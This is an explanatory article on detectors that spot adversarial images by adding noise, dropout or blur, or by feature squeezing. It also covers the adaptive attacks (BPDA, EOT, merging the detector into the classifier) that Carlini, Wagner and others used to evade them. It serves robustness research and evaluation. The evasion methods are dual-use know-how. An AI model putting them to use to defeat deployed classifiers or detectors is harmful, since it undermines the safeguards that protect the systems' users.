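# Detecting adversarial examples by adding noise or simplifying the input, and the attacks that defeat it

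## Adversarial examples, and why noise or blurring might expose them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a well-known case in which a network recognises a photograph of a panda but labels an almost identical copy a gibbon with high confidence.

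One proposed defense adds a check without changing the classifier. The check alters the incoming image slightly, by adding random noise, coarsening the pixel values or blurring it, and compares the classifier's outputs before and after. If the output stays steady for clean (untampered) inputs but shifts for adversarial examples, the comparison can tell them apart. Researchers have built detectors on this idea since about 2017, and others have found ways to evade the main ones.

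### Classifiers, norms and budgets

The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks. Such a network takes an image as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel and colour channel, and computes a raw score for every class. These scores are the logits, z₁(x), z₂(x) and so on. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x))

People treat the softmax outputs as probabilities, and the predicted label is the class with the largest one. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so it is natural to measure the predicted class i's lead over another class j by the log-odds, g(x) = zⱼ(x) − zᵢ(x). This is negative at x and rises to zero at the decision boundary, the surface where the two classes tie.

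Most of the image experiments use one of three public collections. MNIST holds handwritten digits in shades of grey. CIFAR-10 holds small colour pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

Calling a change slight requires a measure of distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three in common use. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which can stay small when many pixels change a little. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of them matches human perception perfectly. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance from the original that an attacker may use.

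The most common setting for attacks on detectors is CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change each one by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If all of them change by the full amount, the total change has an L2 length of about 1.74 when pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

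Changes this small can make an ordinary network misclassify most images. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) chose a budget of 8/255 because it was the smallest at which almost every attack succeeded. Their attack cut one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.2% to 2.6%. On ImageNet, a budget of 2/255 cut the Inception v3 network's accuracy from 76.5% to 7.2%.

### Two standard attacks

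The usual attack within a fixed budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. It needs a loss function L(x, y), which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Starting from a random point within the budget, it repeats one step:

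xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The attack keeps only the sign of each component and moves every value by α in that direction. The projection Π then clips any value that is more than ε from the original. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale, and 20 steps for their hardest test. The loss climbed quickly and levelled off. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were all close together. This is a good reason to trust PGD as a benchmark on networks that do not interfere with their own gradients.

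The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the network choose a target class t:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · h(x + δ)

h(x′) = max( max{zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − zₜ(x′), −κ )

The term h is positive while some other class scores higher than t, and it reaches zero when t's score equals the highest of the others. The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the perturbation small and making the attack succeed, and a binary search finds a value of c close to the smallest that works. The number κ sets the margin by which t must outscore every other class. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 in their main attacks, so a tie is enough. The resulting perturbations are so small that even rounding the image to whole pixel values can degrade them, so when necessary they search neighbouring pixel values to repair the damage.

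*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that each attack produces examples with a characteristic trait. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, until it runs out of steps, so its examples tend to end with higher confidence in the wrong class than clean inputs have in the right one. Going past the point where the top two classes tie does not improve C&W's objective, so its examples end very close to the decision boundary. A detector can pick up either trait, but both come from the attacker's objective, which the attacker is free to change. For instance, raising κ moves the C&W result as far from the boundary as the attacker wants, but requires a larger perturbation.

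### The detectors' shared recipe

A detector of this kind runs the classifier f on both the input x and a noisy or simplified copy T(x). It flags x if the difference D(x) between the outputs f(x) and f(T(x)) exceeds a threshold τ, which the designer sets using clean inputs. Feature squeezing, for example, compares the predictions before and after an operation that removes detail (a squeezer), while the log-odds test measures which way noise shifts the prediction.

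The case for blurring depends on a guess that perturbations are less smooth than photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, whereas an attack may raise one pixel and lower the next. If an attack changed each pixel by 8 steps, with the direction chosen independently by a coin flip, averaging over blocks of 3 × 3 pixels would shrink the perturbation to a typical size of 8/3, or about 2.7 steps, while leaving smooth areas of the picture almost unchanged. But a smooth perturbation would survive the blur as well as the picture does.

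Roth and colleagues offer a similar conjecture for noise. Ordinary training often includes small random disturbances and aims for stable outputs around clean images, but common attacks find perturbations that fit the exact input and become less effective when the input changes.

The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold τ raises both, so a detection rate is only informative alongside the false positive rate. Roth and colleagues fix the false positive rate, for example at 1%, and report the detection rate at that setting.

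A detector's false positive rate matters more when adversarial images are rare, as they are likely to be for a deployed system. Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. On a test set that is half adversarial, 95% of the images it flags are adversarial. Now suppose a service receives a million images, of which 1,000 are adversarial. The detector flags 950 of those, but it also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 clean images, so fewer than one flag in fifty is correct. With a false positive rate of 1% and the same detection rate, there are still 9,990 false alarms, and about one flag in eleven is correct.

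### What noise measures

The noise response has a simple mathematical form when the noise is small. Take the log-odds g for one pair of classes and add Gaussian noise η, drawn independently for each pixel value with mean zero and variance σ². If g is smooth, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

g(x + η) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·η + ½ ηᵀHη

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of g at x. Now average over the noise. The linear term vanishes, because positive and negative draws cancel. In the quadratic term the average of ηᵢηⱼ is zero for two different pixel values and σ² for a value paired with itself, so only the diagonal of H survives, and the sum of the diagonal is the trace:

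E[g(x + η)] − g(x) ≈ (σ²/2) tr(H)

The same expansion appears in *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) for a network's loss and in *Spread Divergence* (2018) for a general function. The scatter around this average comes mainly from the linear term, in which each pixel value contributes σ² times its squared derivative:

Var[g(x + η)] ≈ σ²‖∇g(x)‖²

(The quadratic term adds (σ⁴/2) tr(H²), which is negligible when σ is small.) In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) derive the corresponding result for the whole vector of class probabilities. The vector's expected squared change is the noise variance times the squared norm of its matrix of first derivatives.

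A detector that measures how widely the output scatters therefore estimates the steepness of g, and one that measures the average drift estimates its total curvature. Neither quantity is necessarily related to tampering, so these detectors work only to the extent that steepness or curvature differs between clean inputs and the adversarial examples they are given.

The linear term also explains why a network can still classify an input correctly after random noise is added, even when an adversarial perturbation of the same size makes it fail. If g is linear, an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can shift it by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient components. Noise with σ = ε typically shifts it by ε times the square root of the sum of their squares. With 3,072 components of equal size, the first shift is about 55 times the second. The ratio is smaller for real gradients because their components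 vary more in size.

Measurements on trained networks agree with this account. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) identified 200 directions, shared between images, in which the decision boundaries of two CIFAR-10 networks curve most. Adversarial perturbations had 60% to 64% of their length in the space these directions span, compared with 25% for random noise.

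For a linear boundary, the probability that Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ changes the label is Φ(−r/σ), where r is the input's L2 distance from the boundary and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is one half at the boundary, about 2% at a distance of 2σ, and practically zero at 5σ. A C&W example with κ = 0 is so easy to expose because it lies very close to the boundary. In a linear model, confidence and resistance to noise both follow from r, as Tramèr and colleagues observe for logistic regression. The two are less closely related in deep networks, where an input can be classified confidently and still respond strongly to noise.

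The curvature term is harder to interpret. Fawzi and colleagues measured the boundary at its nearest point to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It was flat in most directions and curved in a few, and on average it bent around the clean image, as a sphere bends around its centre. They call this negative curvature. The same boundary has positive curvature when seen from the other side, where a minimally perturbed copy of the image lies, and they built a detector on this change of sign. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found curvature of both signs at every boundary point they examined on CIFAR-10, with a mean that tended to be negative in normally trained networks. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, made the boundary much flatter.

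These findings are hard to reconcile with the intuition behind noise tests. In high dimensions, adding noise to a point inside a sphere moves it outwards on average. Noise would therefore move a clean image towards the boundary and an adversarial example just outside it further away, weakening the right label and strengthening the wrong one. The log-odds test depends on noise moving an adversarial example back towards its true class.

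The two can both be correct, because the curvature measurements leave out the direction of the gradient and describe points on the boundary, whereas PGD usually ends well beyond it. They suggest that the direction of the drift depends on where the attack stops.

The expansion fails outright in two situations. The first is when the network is not smooth, which is true of most of the networks in question. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, is piecewise linear. It divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each. H is zero inside each region and undefined at the boundaries, so the trace formula, taken literally, predicts no drift. Drift still occurs because noise carries the input across boundaries into regions with different gradients. Novak and colleagues use the number of such crossings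 as a proxy for the second-order term, and in fully connected networks they found fewer crossings near the training data than far from it.

The formula has an exact version for these networks. The drift equals ½ ∫ tr(Hₛ(x)) ds, with s running from 0 to σ², where Hₛ is the Hessian of the function obtained by averaging g over Gaussian noise of variance s. The detector measures the curvature of this averaged function.

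The other failure comes with large noise, because derivatives at x describe the function only close to x. Noise that looks faint in each pixel can still move the input far in 3,072 dimensions. With σ = 8/255, its typical L2 length is 1.74, equal to that of the largest perturbation the L∞ budget allows. Tramèr and colleagues examined an extreme case, a network that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its logits jumped between plateaus when the input changed by less than 0.1%, and the gradient on one plateau did not help predict the next.

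### What the attacker knows

A detection rate is measured against a particular attacker. To test against a static attack, the tester runs PGD or C&W on the classifier alone, then counts how many of the results the detector flags. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of how the detector works to search for an input x′ that the classifier mislabels, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and D(x′) ≤ τ.

An attacker's access to the classifier is separate from their knowledge of the detector. A white-box attacker has the classifier's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and must query the model or train a substitute for it. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) grades knowledge of the detector separately, as zero, limited or perfect. An attack can therefore be white-box towards the classifier but static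 towards the detector, meaning that it takes no account of the detector. A high detection rate against "white-box PGD" may only show that the detector catches attacks of this kind. For random defenses, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that the white-box attacker knows the distribution of the random draws but not the draws themselves.

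Security researchers assume that the attacker knows the defense, a rule that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on cryptography. A widely used method is hard to keep secret and hard to replace once it leaks, whereas a key is easy to change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the rule to machine learning. It allows a defender to keep a value secret if the value is easy to replace and queries to the system cannot reveal it. Fresh noise for each input meets these conditions, but a fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

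On this view, testing a defense against attackers who don't know about it is a bare minimum, and passing gives little reason to expect the defense to hold. A defense that withstands white-box attacks should also withstand black-box ones, but one tested only against black-box attacks may not withstand white-box ones.

Tramèr and colleagues found that almost no defense papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They still got past all thirteen recent defenses they examined, although the designers of most had run adaptive tests themselves. A taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2025 covers attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, according to the OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026).

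### Gradients through rounding and randomness

Rounding and random noise both make it harder for an adaptive attacker to run PGD against a whole detector, including its disturbance of the input. Rounding is a step function whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Random noise changes the gradient at every evaluation.

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for the first obstacle. Suppose that the defended system computes f(S(x)), where S is a squeezer whose output stays close to its input. The derivative of S is useless, but since S(x) ≈ x, the derivative of the identity function can take its place:

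∇ₓ f(S(x)) at x₀ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at S(x₀)

The attacker runs the real squeezer in the forward pass but skips it in the backward pass. Any step that is hard to differentiate can be handled similarly, by replacing it with a similar differentiable function when computing gradients. Using the approximation in the forward pass too made the attack many times weaker in one case and useless in another. With this method, called BPDA, each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

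Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven seemed strong because attackers could not use their gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, using BPDA and related techniques.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with the second obstacle. If f(x; r) is the output for a random draw r, the attacker works on its average. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which a finite number of draws can estimate:

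∇ₓ E[f(x; r)] = E[∇ₓ f(x; r)] ≈ (1/n) Σₘ ∇ₓ f(x; rₘ)

The error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so randomness does little more than increase the attacker's computing time. Averaging also helps the attacker when the defense is not random. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the network with the jumping logits by averaging gradients over 20,000 noisy copies of the input at each step, and reduced its accuracy to 0% after 100 steps.

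An attacker can also combine BPDA and EOT. Against a detector that adds noise and then rounds, the attacker makes n noisy copies of the input, rounds each one in the forward pass, treats the rounding as the identity function in the backward pass, and averages the n gradients before taking the next PGD step.

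## Dropout noise and mean blur in the 2017 test of ten detectors

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues added noise inside the network rather than to the image, using a technique called dropout.

Dropout is normally a training method. At each training step it switches off a random selection of the network's internal units, often half of them in a given layer, so that the network cannot depend on any single one. After training, engineers usually turn dropout off and use the whole network. Feinman and colleagues left it on and ran each image through the network T = 50 times. Each run used a different random sub-network and gave its own vector of class probabilities, ŷᵢ. Their detector measures how much these vectors vary:

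U(x) = (1/T) Σᵢ ŷᵢᵀŷᵢ − ((1/T) Σᵢ ŷᵢ)ᵀ((1/T) Σᵢ ŷᵢ)

U is the variance of each class's probability across the runs, summed over the classes. Suppose there are two classes and two runs, which give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3). The squared lengths of these vectors are 0.82 and 0.58, which average 0.70. The mean vector, (0.8, 0.2), has a squared length of 0.68, so U = 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02. If the runs agreed exactly, U would be zero. The detector flags an image when U exceeds a threshold.

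The reasoning behind it is Bayesian. The sub-networks stand in for different models that all fit the training data, so their predictions should agree on inputs that resemble the data and differ on others. Feinman and colleagues assumed that adversarial examples do not resemble the data.

On CIFAR-10, 92.9% of Feinman and colleagues' C&W examples had a higher U than the original images. However, the result depended heavily on where the attack stopped. When they ran an iterative attack (essentially PGD without the random start), U rose for 83.4% of the images if the attack stopped at the first misclassification, but for only 4.0% if it continued well past the decision boundary.

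To cover this gap, they added a density estimate, which measures how closely the input's representation in the last hidden layer matches those of training images with the predicted label. Density fell for 98.8% of the examples from the longer attack. A detector that combined the two measurements reached an AUC of 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 92.6% on MNIST. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial example a higher score than a random clean or noisy image. These figures are little evidence of how well dropout works alone, since an attacker could defeat it on CIFAR-10 by taking more steps.

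Blurring was first used to recover the correct labels of adversarial images. The main detector in Li and Li (2016), *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, used statistics from the network's internal layers. Once it had flagged an image, Li and Li replaced each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it and classified the result. On ImageNet this raised top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses, from almost 0% to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% on the original images. A 5 × 5 filter recovered less, 68.0%. Li and Li called the experiment "overly simplistic" and meant it mainly to show how easily some perturbations cancel out. The same blur can serve as a detector, because a label that changes under such a mild blur is suspicious.

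### The design of the study

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, including dropout noise and mean blur. Of the other eight, three train a network to recognise adversarial examples, three use principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by its directions of greatest variation, and two compare statistical distributions.

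The study used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks that classified 99.4% and 91.5% of clean images correctly. Carlini and Wagner left out ImageNet because attacks on it are easier. Flipping the lowest bit of each pixel can be enough to change the predicted label. Their main measure was the mean distortion, which is the average L2 length of the perturbations that their C&W attack found, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A useful detector should force the attack to use larger perturbations.

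The 2017 test covered three kinds of attacker: a static attacker, a white-box attacker who has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, and a black-box attacker who knows which detector is in use and how the defender trained it, but has to train a substitute on other data. A black-box test is informative only if the static attack fails and the white-box attack succeeds, because otherwise its result follows from the other two.

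### Turning the detector into an extra class

A white-box attacker needs an image that gets the wrong label and also passes the detector. When the detector is itself a trained network, Carlini and Wagner merge it with the classifier to form a single classifier that has one more class, "adversarial". Let Z(x) be the classifier's N logits, and let D(x) be the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the image. The merged classifier G has the logits

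G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (1 + D(x)) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ, with n = N

If D(x) is positive, the extra logit is the largest, so G assigns the image to the adversarial class. If D(x) is negative, the extra logit is smaller than the largest original logit, so G keeps the classifier's label. This requires the largest original logit to be positive, which can be ensured by adding the same constant to every original logit without changing the classifier's probabilities. The C&W attack then works on G without modification.

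The following invented numbers show an attack that tries to turn a cat into a dog:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Ship | D(x) | Extra logit | G's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | Cat |
| After an attack on the classifier alone | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 × 5 = 7 | Adversarial |
| After an attack on G | 4.2 | 5 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | Dog |

In the second row, the classifier is already wrong, but the detector flags the image. The C&W loss subtracts the target's logit from the highest of the others, which gives 7 − 5 = 2. Because this is positive, the attack continues, and it can make progress by lowering D(x). In the third row, the difference is 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, so the image satisfies both conditions and the attack only has to keep the perturbation small.

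Carlini and Wagner used this construction against Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues' detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers. The detector caught 99% of the examples from two simple attacks on CIFAR-10. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train detected 81% of static C&W examples, with a false positive rate of 28%. The attack on G evaded the detector completely and raised the mean distortion only from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still invisible.

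### Attacking the blur and the network together

Blurring worked fairly well against static attacks. It corrected the classification of 80% of C&W examples with κ = 0, whose mean distortion was 2.05. An attacker who ignored the blur and aimed for higher confidence needed about three times as much distortion to keep the examples misclassified after blurring.

The mean blur averages each 3 × 3 block, which is a convolution with nine equal weights, the same kind of operation that the network's own layers perform. Carlini and Wagner therefore treated the blur as an additional first layer, defined F′(x) = F(blur(x)), and ran the C&W attack on F′. Taking the blur into account did not increase the mean distortion.

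By the chain rule, the gradient of F′ is the network's gradient at the blurred image, passed through the same blur, except near the edges of the image. Each step of the attack therefore changes neighbouring pixels by similar amounts. The resulting perturbation is smooth, so the blur leaves it mostly intact. The attack doesn't need BPDA because the blur, unlike rounding, has a useful gradient.

This attack controls only the label after blurring. To evade a detector that compares the labels before and after blurring, the unblurred image must also get the same wrong label. The natural way to do this is to sum the losses for F and F′, much as Carlini and Wagner did with the sub-networks in their attack on dropout.

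### Fooling many sub-networks at once

Carlini and Wagner ran the network with dropout 30 times per image and used a threshold of 0.02. On MNIST, this detected 96% of the examples from the same two simple attacks, with a false positive rate below 1%. It also detected 75% of static C&W examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack used the extra-class construction, with U(x) − 0.02 in place of D(x). It largely failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They say it failed because U depends on probabilities while the rest of the loss depends on logits, so no single value of the constant c balances the two. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely change when the logits do, so the attack probably had little gradient to follow in some places.

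Their second attack left U out of the loss. It begins by drawing K random dropout patterns and freezing each one, which gives K ordinary networks with logits Z¹, …, Zᴷ. It then computes the C&W loss term h for the target class t on every network and adds up the results:

ℓ′(x′) = Σₖ hₖ(x′)

Gradient descent changes the image to reduce this sum while keeping the perturbation small. If K is large enough, an image that fools all K networks will probably also fool a sub-network the attacker has never seen. This attack is an early use of the idea behind EOT.

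The two runs in the earlier example agree on the label but still give U = 0.02, so agreement alone does not guarantee a low U. U must be low if the runs are also confident, because the squared length of a probability vector is at most 1. If m is the target's average probability over the runs, U cannot exceed 1 − m². With m = 0.99 the limit is 0.0199, just under the threshold. An adversarial example that makes the sub-networks confident enough in the target will therefore pass the detector.

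Smith and Gal (2018) describe a similar limit in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. Mutual information, a measure of disagreement that U approximates, cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction, and attacks reduce that entropy as a side effect of pushing the prediction towards the wrong class.

The second attack evaded the dropout detector 98% of the time. It raised the mean distortion on MNIST from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the level at which people begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10, the mean distortion rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained imperceptible. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, would change each color value by about 5 out of 255.

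Carlini and Wagner judged dropout the hardest of the ten to defeat and the only one they had not completely broken. The attacker does not know which units will be off, so the perturbation has to work on nearly all the sub-networks. That is almost as hard as fooling a separate network whose parameters the attacker cannot see, which takes about four times the usual distortion on CIFAR-10. The evading examples often fooled a second dropout network trained on different data. Carlini and Wagner also describe 3.68 as the largest distortion that any of the ten required, although their figure for the density estimate on MNIST is 3.81. Dropout stands out because it increased the distortion an attacker needed on both datasets, while the density estimate was useless on CIFAR-10.

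### How dropout fared in later tests

The fivefold increase is relative to the smallest perturbation that fools an undefended network, and many attackers can use larger perturbations than that. On CIFAR-10, evasion required an average L2 perturbation of 1.1. This is less than the 1.74 allowed by the common L∞ limit of 8/255, although the two norms permit differently shaped perturbations.

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested dropout at this budget on a mixture of half clean and half adversarial images. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining ones over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5% on this measure, chance would give 50%, and a detector that rejected every clean image first would score 12.5%. Dropout scored 22.9% on CIFAR-10 against PGD, even though the attack was designed only to change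 the label. The model was mostly more certain about the adversarial images than about the clean ones. Adding 40 attack steps to reduce uncertainty lowered the score to 19.7%. Feng and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the average prediction instead of by U, but their result is consistent with the 4.0% that Feinman and colleagues found for their longer attack.

Smith and Gal had reported better results for dropout on photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found several errors in the code, including a softmax applied twice and faulty cropping of the noisy images used for comparison. Once these errors were corrected, detection was no better than chance.

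A better approximation to Bayesian inference might help, but the evidence is weak. Feng and colleagues also tested networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is much more exact but takes much more computation. Against the attack that also targeted uncertainty, these networks scored 60.2% on MNIST and 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) studied Gaussian process classifiers, whose uncertainty varies more smoothly, and found that the classifiers' confidence and uncertainty could both look normal when the label was wrong.

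A defender could instead flag images with suspiciously low uncertainty. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) tests this reversed rule but notes that an attacker could defeat it by limiting how far the uncertainty moves from its original value.

### Properties of the attack or of adversarial examples

Most of the ten methods were based on a measured difference between clean and adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner found that these differences often came from the particular attack or dataset. One PCA method, by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, detected static attacks on MNIST because adversarial examples had larger coefficients on the principal components that contribute least to clean images. Those components mostly describe border pixels, which are nearly always black in MNIST and which the attack had changed. An attacker can avoid this by leaving the border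 unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

Feinman and colleagues found that the density estimate fell for 92.4% of their C&W examples on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner found that it rose for 80% of theirs, but they used a different network and the L2 version of the attack, while Feinman and colleagues had used the L0 version.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separated adversarial examples from ordinary images. Such a property may still exist, but their conclusion means that a difference found with one attack is not evidence of it. The first lesson they gave in a talk on the study was to distinguish such differences from intrinsic properties.

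Their guidelines for testing a new detector follow from these failures:

- Use strong iterative attacks, because most detectors that catch simple ones fail against better ones.
- Show that a white-box attacker fails. This means building a differentiable function that is low when an image both fools the classifier and passes the detector, then minimising it with a strong attack.
- Report the detection rate together with the false positive rate, at least at a false positive rate of 1%.
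- Test on more than MNIST.
- Publish the code. The designers of seven of the ten methods had not, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them.

Feinman and colleagues had already done several of these things. They used three datasets, included a C&W attack and released their code, but they did not attack the detector itself. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) calls such an attack the most important part of an evaluation. He compares a defense tested only on existing attacks to a cipher that shifts each letter by 14 places because someone has broken the version that shifts by 13, which stops the old attack but is no more secure.

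Among recent detector papers, *GraphRectify* (2026) uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector together in its final evaluation. *Learning to Verify* (2026) calls for attacking every detector under comparison directly and checking that the perturbations stay within the budget.

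## Feature squeezing: comparing predictions before and after removing detail

When Carlini and Wagner tested the mean blur, they gave the classifier only the blurred copy of each image. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) kept the original as well and compared the classifier's outputs on the two. They presented the final version in 2018 at NDSS, a security conference.

Feature squeezing is based on the idea that image files hold far more detail than people need to recognize what is in them. A pixel in an ordinary color picture can take about 16 million values, yet people can recognize what is in most black-and-white photographs. The extra detail gives an attacker more ways to alter an image. A squeezer turns many slightly different images into the same one, so it should erase many perturbations without changing the label of a clean image.

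Xu and colleagues advise against classifying only the squeezed copy. If an attacker knows that squeezing turns the image pure black and white, with the cutoff at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, they can set every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51. The image then looks uniformly grey to people but becomes any picture the attacker chooses after squeezing. Comparing the classifier's outputs before and after squeezing reveals the attack, because the outputs for the grey image and the hidden picture are very different.

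### Rounding pixel values

The simplest squeezer is bit-depth reduction. To reduce a pixel value v between 0 and 1 to i bits, multiply it by 2ⁱ − 1, round to the nearest whole number and divide by 2ⁱ − 1 again:

Qᵢ(v) = round((2ⁱ − 1) · v) / (2ⁱ − 1)

At 3 bits the multiplier is 7, so only eight values remain: 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. Suppose an attacker raises two pixels by 8/255, which is about 0.031:

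| Pixel | Value | Value × 7 | Rounded | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, clean | 0.420 | 2.94 | 3 | 0.429 |
| First, attacked | 0.451 | 3.16 | 3 | 0.429 |
| Second, clean | 0.490 | 3.43 | 3 | 0.429 |
| Second, attacked | 0.521 | 3.65 | 4 | 0.571 |

Rounding removes the change to the first pixel. The second pixel crosses a rounding boundary and jumps a whole level, about 36/255, which is four and a half times the attacker's change.

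How often each of these two outcomes occurs depends on the picture. If the pixel values are spread evenly between the levels, a shift of 8/255 carries about 22% of them across a boundary, and each of those changes by 1/7. The average change is then 0.22 × 1/7, or about 0.031, the same as the original shift. So in a picture with many shades, rounding concentrates a widespread perturbation in fewer pixels without reducing its average size.

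Rounding works much better on MNIST, because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. With 1 bit and a cutoff of 0.5, a change of 0.30 does not change the rounded value of a pixel that started below 0.20 or above 0.80. Rounding to 1 bit restored the correct label of every C&W L∞ example that Xu and colleagues made on MNIST, and it lowered accuracy on clean digits only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

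### Smoothing with medians and similar patches

Rounding doesn't help against an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, since a pixel that goes from black to white is still white after rounding. Against these attacks, Xu and colleagues use median smoothing, which slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values inside it. Their window is usually 2 × 2, and they use the larger of the two middle values as the median.

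If a median filter's window holds 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33, it outputs 0.32, the larger of the two middle values. An attacker who changes the 0.31 to 1.00 raises the output only to 0.33, whereas the mean would rise by 0.17. The filter therefore suits perturbations that look like isolated specks. But raising all four values by 0.03 also raises the median by 0.03, so rounding is better suited to small changes to many pixels.

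The MNIST results follow this division closely. Rounding to 1 bit restored none of the C&W L0 examples, which change few pixels, while a 3 × 3 median filter restored about 60% of them. For the L∞ version, rounding restored all the examples and the median filter restored fewer than half. On CIFAR-10, a 2 × 2 median filter restored between 83% and 88% of C&W examples in all three norms, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images more, from 94.84% to 89.29%.

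Another squeezer, non-local means, is used for color images. It replaces each patch with a weighted average of similar patches from a wider area around it. If the perturbation differs from patch to patch, averaging cancels part of it. Edges survive better than under an ordinary blur because the method mixes only patches that look alike. The CIFAR-10 detector compares 3 × 3 patches within a 13 × 13 area.

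### The joint score

If p(x) is the vector of softmax probabilities and S₁, S₂, … are the squeezers, the detector's score is the largest L1 distance between the original vector and a squeezed one:

s(x) = maxₖ ‖p(x) − p(Sₖ(x))‖₁

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences over all classes. It is 0 when the two vectors are equal and 2 when the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and of another class afterwards. Here is an invented image that an attacker has turned from a cat into a dog:

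| Version | Cat | Dog | Ship | L1 distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | |
| Rounded to 5 bits | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.20 |
| 2 × 2 median | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 + 0.70 + 0 = 1.40 |
| Non-local means | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 + 0.40 + 0 = 0.80 |

The joint score of 1.40 exceeds the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402, so the detector flags the image. Because the joint score is the maximum across squeezers, one effective squeezer is enough to detect an adversarial image. It also means a clean image's score comes from the squeezer that changes its prediction the most.

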